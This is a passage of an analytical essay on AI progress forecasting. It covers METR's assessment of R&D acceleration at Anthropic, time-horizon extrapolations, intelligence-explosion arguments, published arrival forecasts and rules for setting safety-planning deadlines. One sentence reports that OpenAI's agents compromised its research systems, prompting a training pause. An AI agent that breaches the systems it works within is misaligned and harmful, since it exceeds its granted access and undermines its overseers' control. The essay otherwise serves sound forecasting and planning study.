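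Forty hours is also at her January 80th percentile, so the outcome is only moderately surprising. It is less than half of her March guess, although the year was not over and she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true figure. She may have overcorrected after one model whose horizon METR could estimate only very roughly. Forecasters who change the growth rate after every release will tend to make this mistake, but they will miss a real break in the trend if they never change it.

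### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The details here come from a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

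METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

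When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at every level, but the scale is partly a convention.

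METR's time horizons don't show a similar twofold speedup. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later was no shorter than METR's January estimate for models since 2024. The two results may still be compatible, because the horizon update covers public models from several companies, while the assessment included models Anthropic had not released.

Unreleased models are important evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it, but the later Opus 4.7 was within a point of the trend. Someone who saw only public models could reasonably take Mythos for a one-off jump, perhaps from an unusually large training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a valid reading but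 argues that the newer internal models rule it out.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

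Readers can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could accelerate other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Even for those who saw it, much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

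There is some reason to trust the direction of the result. METR chose to disclose the redactions, and its finding surprised well-informed forecasters. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

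There is also indirect evidence in Anthropic's code output. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from standard economic models that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and unnecessary code would make the true figure much smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

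### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably much more than doubled research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) converts one figure to the other in three steps.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which let a company do more with the same compute. Let $c$ be the growth rate of training compute and $s$ the growth rate from better methods. If overall progress speeds up by a factor $m$ while $c$ stays the same, the new rate $s'$ from better methods has to satisfy $c+s' = m(c+s)$, so

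$$\frac{s'}{s} = m + (m-1)\frac{c}{s}$$

With $m=2$, methods must improve 3 times as fast if compute and methods had contributed equally, and 2.5 times as fast if compute had contributed half as much as methods. Cotra gives this range of 2.5–3, then widens it to 2–3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that methods improve in proportion to $L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$, where $L$ is research labour and $E$ is the compute available for experiments. If $E$ grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.

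Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. At twice the pace, labour has to grow faster to prevent a slowdown, but the human workforce grows at about its old rate. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about tenfold once fast progress has lasted several months. She compares this to each researcher doing ten days of work in a day. That is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people can't all work on the next step at once.

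The tenfold figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If compute and methods had contributed equally, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up would imply 2.6 to 25 times the labour, even before the third step. The exponent of one half matters as much. A 2.5-fold improvement in methods would require 3.7 times the labour with an exponent of 0.7, and 21 times with an exponent of 0.3.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain, surprisingly close to her result. That agreement supports her result only if people can judge their own productivity. In a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may still be poor judges of how much the tools help.

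The same arithmetic also supports a sceptical argument. If doubling progress takes ten times the labour, adding labour has only a weak effect. Under the equal-contribution assumption, quadrupling progress would take 49 times the original labour, again before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI might supply that labour, since a company can run many copies of a model at high speed, but further acceleration requires very large increases in research labour.

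### Nearer automation and a self-sustaining explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR result strong evidence that AI will do all AI research sooner than he had expected, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating into an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement until it far exceeds human ability, even with a fixed supply of chips.

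An explosion requires a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself. Better AI must supply more research labour, which must increase total research effort, which must produce enough further improvement to continue the cycle. This is the earlier condition that $\gamma$ must exceed $\beta$, meaning that with each advance, research effort must rise faster than the difficulty of further advances.

Davidson now thinks better AI supplies much more labour than he used to believe. He has also become slightly more optimistic about how much improvement a given research effort produces, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected. He is least sure whether extra labour is much use without extra chips.

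Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also named computing time for experiments as the main constraint. One said that there was already a backlog of experiments, so abundant intellectual labour would not speed up progress enormously.

The twofold speed-up counts against the strictest version of this view, because a large increase in labour would have made little difference if computing power had already been limiting progress completely. But a bottleneck could appear later. If labour alone can never more than triple the pace, for example, a twofold speed-up has already used half of the possible gain. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so researchers would need more training compute to find or use them. One reply is that if labour were such a poor substitute for computing power, the share of companies'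 budgets spent on chips should fall as chips get cheaper, which does not seem to be happening.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He saw no runaway acceleration in the data at the time, and he expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, but with no sudden runaway. METR's findings weaken his case but do not refute it, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain further acceleration. Davidson now considers the loop stronger than he used to, but still thinks it may or may not be strong enough to sustain itself.

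Progress could become much faster even without an intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Cotra's estimate of the current speed-up in methods, 2 to 3 times, is already at the bottom of that range, although the two estimates use different baseline periods. Davidson expects automation to make overall progress 2 to 3 times as fast even if the feedback loop fades, and he thinks society isn't ready for that.

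The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, is more confident that an explosion is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November, even with the settings of their most aggressive forecaster. When they extend the recent pace without further acceleration, they get AI that can replace a company's human researchers by the end of 2027. Requiring their full model to match the 1.7-fold speed-up brings the median forward to February 2027. Most of their urgency therefore comes from the recent pace, since further acceleration moves the date by less than a year.

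### When each doubling takes less time

If the feedback loop is strong enough, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes time $T$ and each later doubling takes 10% less than the last. The total time for all of them is

$$T\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots\right) = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10\,T$$

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within ten times the time the first one takes. In the notation used for world population, this is hyperbolic growth with $B$ at about 0.15. A bottleneck has to end such a trend before that time is up, but a great deal could happen first.

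With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months as the starting point, small differences in how the doubling time changes have large effects later:

| Change in each doubling time | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for all doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% shorter | 9.8 months | 23 months | 3 years |
| 5% shorter | 10.3 months | 29 months | 6 years |
| none | 10.8 months | 36 months | no limit |
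| 10% longer | 11.9 months | 57 months | no limit |

METR's horizon data can't yet show which row is right, because its estimates of the doubling time have not fallen steadily. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of four, or two doublings, which is far more than the difference between the rows after a year.

Even if the horizon's doubling time clearly shortened, that might not mean AI was speeding up its own development. Cotra suggests that very long tasks may mostly consist of shorter ones. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, but teams routinely divide a month-long software project into parts. If an AI system can do 80-hour tasks reliably, a group of such systems might handle projects of almost any length, with some assigning work to the others. The measured horizon could then rise sharply after only a modest improvement in ability.

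Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into smaller parts will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months and workers benefit from understanding the whole project. One of her colleagues proposed measuring projects by the calendar time a large human team would need, which would discount the parts that people can do in parallel.

The table's fastest and slowest paths complete the next three doublings, an eightfold rise in the horizon, within about two months of each other. A plan for 2027 therefore depends little on whether progress is gently accelerating or slowing, unless a bottleneck stops it abruptly. The difference matters more for a plan that runs to 2030, because a thousandfold rise takes under two years on the fastest path and nearly five on the slowest.

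## From a growth rate to an arrival date

If a quantity keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time until it reaches a threshold is

$$t = T_2 \times \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

where $T_2$ is the doubling time, $h$ the present level and $H$ the threshold. The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. In Kurzweil's genome example, going from 1% to 100% takes 6.6 doublings, so at one doubling a year the work takes a little under seven years.

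For AI, forecasters usually apply the formula to METR's time horizon. From the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, a work month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, which takes 12 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months and 24 at the original seven. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away, or 25 and 49 months. The newest figure is higher, at about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Counting from November 2026, it gives these waits:

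| Threshold (50% success) | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one work month | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| one work year | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| ten work years | 9.0 | 32 months (mid-2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |

The new starting level barely changes the dates. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster starting from 16 hours in May would also have expected a work-year horizon in mid-2028.

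### Errors in the threshold and in the doubling time

Raising the threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings to the wait, whatever the original threshold, which is 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. If the doubling time is twice as long as assumed, the wait doubles, which has the same effect as raising the threshold by a factor of $H/h$. That factor is 50 for a threshold of one work year but only about 4 for one work month. So the more distant the threshold, the more the doubling time matters relative to the choice of threshold.

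A forecast from 2025 would have gone wrong in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released that April, at around 110 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes 4.4 doublings, so the formula would have predicted a 40-hour horizon in November 2027, a year after METR reported one.

### Whether any horizon marks advanced AI

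Choosing $H$ is the harder problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because the people METR timed were new to the projects and the tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score.

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose the weakest field trails software by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, but improves just as quickly. AI would then reach any given horizon in that field three years later than in software at the fast rate, and almost six years later at the slow rate. Reaching a given horizon on software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do most intellectual work by then.

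Counting doublings also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found this roughly true for tasks longer than half an hour, but every threshold in the table is well beyond the longest tasks in their data.

Forecasters have had to choose a required horizon anyway. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The model's strength makes his reaction understandable, but it isn't evidence about how long a horizon an AI needs before a software company can do without engineers.

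Kokotajlo also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which probably mattered more than the change in threshold. For a model with an 80% horizon of one hour, the two changes together cut the wait from 69 months to 44. If the threshold is changed first, that saves about 9 of the 25 months, and the shorter doubling time saves the other 16. His published median for the Automated Coder moved by less, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

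By August the group had lost some faith in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and even whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

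$$t = T_2 \times \log_2\frac{U_H-1}{U-1}$$

Here $U$ is the present uplift and $U_H$ is the uplift of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The threshold matters less in this version. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the group's full model, adds only three and a half months. But the present level is very uncertain. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. The Automated Coder arrives in September 2027 if the starting point is 4, and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey's figure may be too high, because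 it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity.

Lifland and colleagues also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and found that all three gave similar dates, which they consider somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the methods differ only in how they set the amount of progress required. All three use the same model to estimate how soon that progress will happen.

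Another option is to measure the share of tasks that AI has taken over. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research work AI does at various levels of automation, and the AI Futures Project has extrapolated it. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that even 100% on such a chart would mark a sudden change. He points out that AI already writes nearly all the code for many software teams, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

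His precedent is a good one, but it covers a single year in which the models were also changing quickly. If AI also learned to do the work in between, the last few percent of automation could matter more than all the rest.

### Success rates on real work

OpenAI has begun to measure how well its coding agents do research tasks that its staff give them, and it published the latest results in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

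These success rates are far lower than METR's chart would suggest for a model with a horizon of a work week. They also depend heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

The data have their own weaknesses. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the lengths are estimates. OpenAI explains in an earlier report with the same main title, from September, that an AI system judged whether each task succeeded and that the analysis left out uncertain cases. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they now delegate harder work than in March, agents have improved more than the figures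 show.

A rough way to convert these rates into horizons is to place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw the type of curve METR uses through the two points. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks but faster than METR's original seven months. The October horizon is about an eighteenth of a work week.

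### Naam's comparison

In his essay disputing METR's chart, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and compares them with what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the two companies (Google's data are in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model). For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

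Naam also gives larger ratios. His reconstruction puts the best 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But the larger ratios compare the companies' results with the strongest model available at the time, so the increase from 33 to 133 doesn't mean that the gap quadrupled.

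In an addendum, Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The first has some merit, because the index wasn't designed to give times, and the conversion adds error to 80% horizons that were already uncertain. The second applies mainly to the larger ratios. It can't explain a 33-fold gap between two figures for the same model, though Anthropic's agents might do better on real work than OpenAI's. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data.

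Impossible tasks could explain a good deal. Researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work, while people have completed most of METR's tasks. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, the impossible tasks alone would make the measured horizon about five times too short.

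Differences in whose working time is being estimated may explain even more of the gap between the two sets of data. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its hired testers on code the engineers maintained. If OpenAI's estimates describe staff who know the code, the same task would count as much shorter at OpenAI than at METR. Adjusting for this would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of between 2 and 7. The benchmark figures would still be a poor guide to replacing staff, because an AI system that replaces an experienced employee has to match that employee.

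### How long the gap delays arrival

If the gap stays constant, it delays the date modestly. A factor of 33 is about 5 doublings, so real work lags the tests by 18 months at the fast rate and 35 months at the slow one. A factor of 41 adds another month or two.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. In that case the delay depends on how far away the threshold is. Suppose that an AI system has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes on real work and one 33 times as long on tests. Counting from September 2026, the waits are:

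| 80% horizon | Doubling time | One work month | One work year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on tests | 3.6 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| on real work, constant gap | 3.6 months | 35 months | 48 months |
| on real work, widening gap | 5 months | 49 months | 66 months |
| on real work, widening faster | 7 months | 68 months | 93 months |

AI systems then reach a work-year horizon in early 2029 on tests, and between 2030 and 2034 on real work. The delay matters, but it is short for anyone planning over decades.

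A much slower trend is possible. The two OpenAI data points used above also give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles every year and a half and wouldn't reach a work year until the late 2040s. But this calculation extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group, so small changes in the data can reverse the result. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. The doubling time would then be under five months, even though the agents had done worse. The gap does seem to be widening at 50% success, where the calculation is more reliable, but nobody can yet say how fast it is widening at 80%.

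### Current arrival distributions

Serious forecasters don't give a single date. They give an arrival distribution, a set of probabilities for when advanced AI will appear. The main forecasts from 2026 use different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 |
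| Lifland, August | Automated Coder | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 |
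| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | median 2047 |

The August figures come from the same update as the uplift method. In November, Lifland and colleagues turned to later milestones. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

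Most of the group's methods put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods are not fully independent, since several use Anthropic's staff surveys or its automation chart, and METR's assessment of the company was the biggest influence on the forecast. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

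Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, isn't fully independent, because he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates. His most likely year is 2031, but his median is three years later because he leaves room for very late dates in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are generalists with strong forecasting records.

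The forecasts also depend on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, so its dates are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Slowdowns do happen, as when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents had compromised its research systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are conditional on the milestone coming this century, so the panel's unconditional medians would be later.

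### How much of the spread is definition

The predicted dates differ partly because the milestones are defined differently. An Automated Coder is a narrower achievement than an AI that beats professionals in every office job, so one would expect it years earlier. Companies define their own targets even more loosely. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern works under human direction on well-defined tasks, so OpenAI can say it has met that goal even though its agents complete only about a third of the longer tasks without help.

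But people disagree widely about the same milestone too. The three August forecasts use one definition and versions of one model, yet their medians are more than two years apart and their 90% dates span four decades. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that an AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028. Alexander gives 25% by 2027 to AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which sounds easier, so we would expect it to have the higher probability.

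The panel's experts expect their milestone about 22 years after 2028, and by the threshold formula, a stricter definition alone can explain little of that gap. Even at seven months per doubling, 22 years is nearly 38 doublings, so the experts' threshold would have to be more than a hundred billion times as high to account for the gap. No plausible difference between "top experts" and "90th-percentile professionals" is that large. The experts must expect the trend to slow a great deal or think that it measures the wrong thing.

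The word "every" in the panel's question may matter more than the level of skill, because the milestone is reached only when the last occupation is. That occupation might depend on the kind of judgement that models lacked in METR's November tasks. If models are slow to improve at it, the panel could be right about its milestone even if software horizons keep doubling every few months.

Some of the panel may also have been forecasting when AI will do these jobs, rather than when it will be able to. Astral Codex Ten gives an even chance that it takes more than ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them. Adding ten years to Alexander's median gives 2044, close to the superforecasters' 2047. But the panel's question was about ability, so this can be only part of the explanation.

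The timing of the polls explains less. The panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and its members might give earlier dates today. But Kokotajlo's forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by only a year or two after that report, and a similar shift would leave the panel's medians in the mid-to-late 2040s.

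## From an arrival date to a planning deadline

Current forecasts for advanced AI run from early 2027 to the second half of the century. Planners have to turn these forecasts into a planning deadline, the date by which they assume protective work must be finished. The last premise of the argument for short deadlines is that planners should choose an early date from the distribution of forecasts rather than the middle one. The loss from choosing an early date depends on each project's lead time, the time it needs before it yields any protection. A company might improve its computer security within a year, whereas a treaty or a new field of research can take many years.

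### Turchin's earliest-date rule

Turchin argued for the early date in a 2018 paper, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, and again in his 2021 update. He compares advanced AI to a bridge that may collapse. An inspector's estimate of the median collapse date isn't much help, because half of all collapses happen before it. Similarly, safety work that is ready on the median date for advanced AI comes too late half the time, and Turchin assumes that being late could mean a global catastrophe. He therefore plans for the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 5%, although the summary of the 2021 version uses 10%.

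To find that date, Turchin used a poll of AI researchers in which the probability of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018. At that rate, it reaches 5% in 2022. By 2021 he had moved the earliest date to about 2025, and he settled on "before 2030" to allow for error.

Both 2022 and 2025 passed without AI of the kind he meant, and he concedes that some of his earliest dates were clearly wrong. This is weak evidence against the rule, since a date given a 5% chance should pass without such AI 19 times out of 20. For the same reason, almost nothing could show the rule to be wrong. "Before 2030" could still prove right, and it looks much less extreme than it did in 2021, when the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of arrival before 2031 and put the median at 2045.

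The history of median forecasts supports Turchin's case for an early deadline better than his own dates do. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces a chart showing that, within five years, the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5. Someone who had begun a thirty-year programme based on the old forecast would now expect to finish decades too late. An early deadline allows for forecasting errors as well as bad luck. But forecasters know least about the early end of the distribution. If the probability in Turchin's poll had risen half as fast, his 5% date would have been 2026 instead of 2022.

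The main objection is that the rule ignores what planners give up by following it. Turchin partly concedes this. Using the poll's figures, he estimates a 0.003% chance that advanced AI will arrive tomorrow. That is too high by a strict standard he cites, but he accepts that little can be done about a risk so close. He adds that rushed action may impede slower efforts that would give "the largest aggregated probability of survival". If the goal is to maximize that probability, a slow project that usually finishes in time can be better than a quick one that nearly always does, and the earliest date has no special status.

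The rule also leaves very little time under current forecasts. Two of the three August forecasts from the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, five months after publication, and almost no protective project can go from start to finish in that time.

### Benefit and lead time

A better rule multiplies a project's benefit by the chance that it is ready in time:

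$$\text{value} = b \times P(T > L)$$

Here $b$ is the benefit of the finished project, $L$ its lead time and $T$ the time until advanced AI arrives. Suppose that project A is ready in one year and worth 2 units, while project B is ready in eight years and worth 5:

| Chance of arrival after year 1 | Chance of arrival after year 8 | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
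| 80% | 20% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In the first row, a planner following the 10% rule would have a one-year deadline and would drop B, the more valuable project. A planner following the 5% rule would have to drop both, because even A has a 10% chance of being late.

If the chance of arrival is the same every year, B beats A as long as that chance is below about 12%, which puts the median a little over five years away. Current forecasts fall on both sides of that line. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, so by his forecast B is worth less than 0.5 and A about 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts its medians in 2047 and 2050, which makes B worth more than 2.5, and A can't be worth more than 2. (The two forecasts concern different milestones, so the comparison is loose.)

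Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so the project keeps 80% of its value. His own distribution reaches 10% after three years, so by Turchin's rule he should not have started. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

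*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord allows for a larger loss. He says a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. The arithmetic is right, but the multiples are much harder to estimate than the loss. Ord's examples are his book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he co-founded, which now has more than 10,000 members. He chose both with hindsight, after they had succeeded. Most people who start a book or an organisation can't know in advance that it will do 100 times as much good as the alternative.

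The formula assigns no value to an unfinished project, which is sometimes an underestimate. Nesov points out in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that researchers could hand an incomplete agenda to a later AI system, which might continue the work. If unfinished projects kept a sixth of their value, A and B would tie in the second row of the table. Keeping that much value seems plausible for a well-documented line of research, but much less so for a half-negotiated treaty.

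### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

The formula also gives a project the same benefit whenever AI arrives, as long as the project is ready by then. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that work aimed at early arrival often has a larger benefit because fewer people will have prepared. If AI arrives in three years, only people working now can help make it safe, whereas if it arrives in thirty, other people will have worked on its safety for three decades.

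He turns this into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort, so an extra unit of work adds less the more work there already is. He then compares extra work on AI that arrives "soon" (S), within 20 years of 2015, with extra work on AI that arrives "later" (L), in the 50 years after that:

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

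The first ratio compares the probabilities of the two scenarios, the second how relevant today's work is to each, and the third how much work each problem will receive in total. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable even though early arrival was much less likely.

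His second model assumes that work on a problem leads to more work on it. If both fields grow exponentially, making one of them 1% larger today makes it 1% larger permanently. A given amount of work is a bigger percentage of a smaller field, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the early one. The result is $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$, so work on later arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

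Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models. The inputs are very uncertain, so the first model gives anything from 0.12, with the lowest estimate of each ratio, to 153, with the highest. More than half of his "soon" period has now passed, and forecasters consider arrival before 2035 far more likely than his colleagues did. That strengthens the case for early work, but the growth of the field since 2015 weakens it.

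The same logarithmic assumption shows how to split a budget. Suppose that work for early arrival is useless if AI comes late, and the other way round. Let $p$ be the probability of early arrival, and suppose that other people will later add $R$ times today's budget to the work on late arrival. The best share of today's budget for early arrival is then

$$x = p\,(1+R)$$

up to a maximum of the whole budget. With a 10% chance of early arrival and no later help, early arrival gets 10%. If others will add four times today's budget, it gets half, and if they will add nine times, it gets everything. A small chance of early arrival can therefore justify most of today's effort, without any rule about earliest dates. The result depends on those later workers turning up, and it leaves out the effect in the second model, where work done today helps to recruit them.

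Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, reaches a similar position without a model. He thinks AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and that even a chance of a little over 10% requires a detailed plan. Such a plan should assume only two or three years remain, so it can't count on scientific breakthroughs in AI safety or on major treaties and laws. He asks what a company should do if it fully expected advanced AI by 2027 and refused to accept more than a three-month delay.

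This exercise is useful because it makes planners work with the tools they already have. But a reader replying to *What's the short timeline plan?* objected that assuming governments won't react in time leaves out all the work that might make them react. The objection is strong for a government, which can't sensibly treat its own inaction as fixed, but weaker for a company's safety team, which has to be ready in case no law is passed.

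### What a short horizon costs

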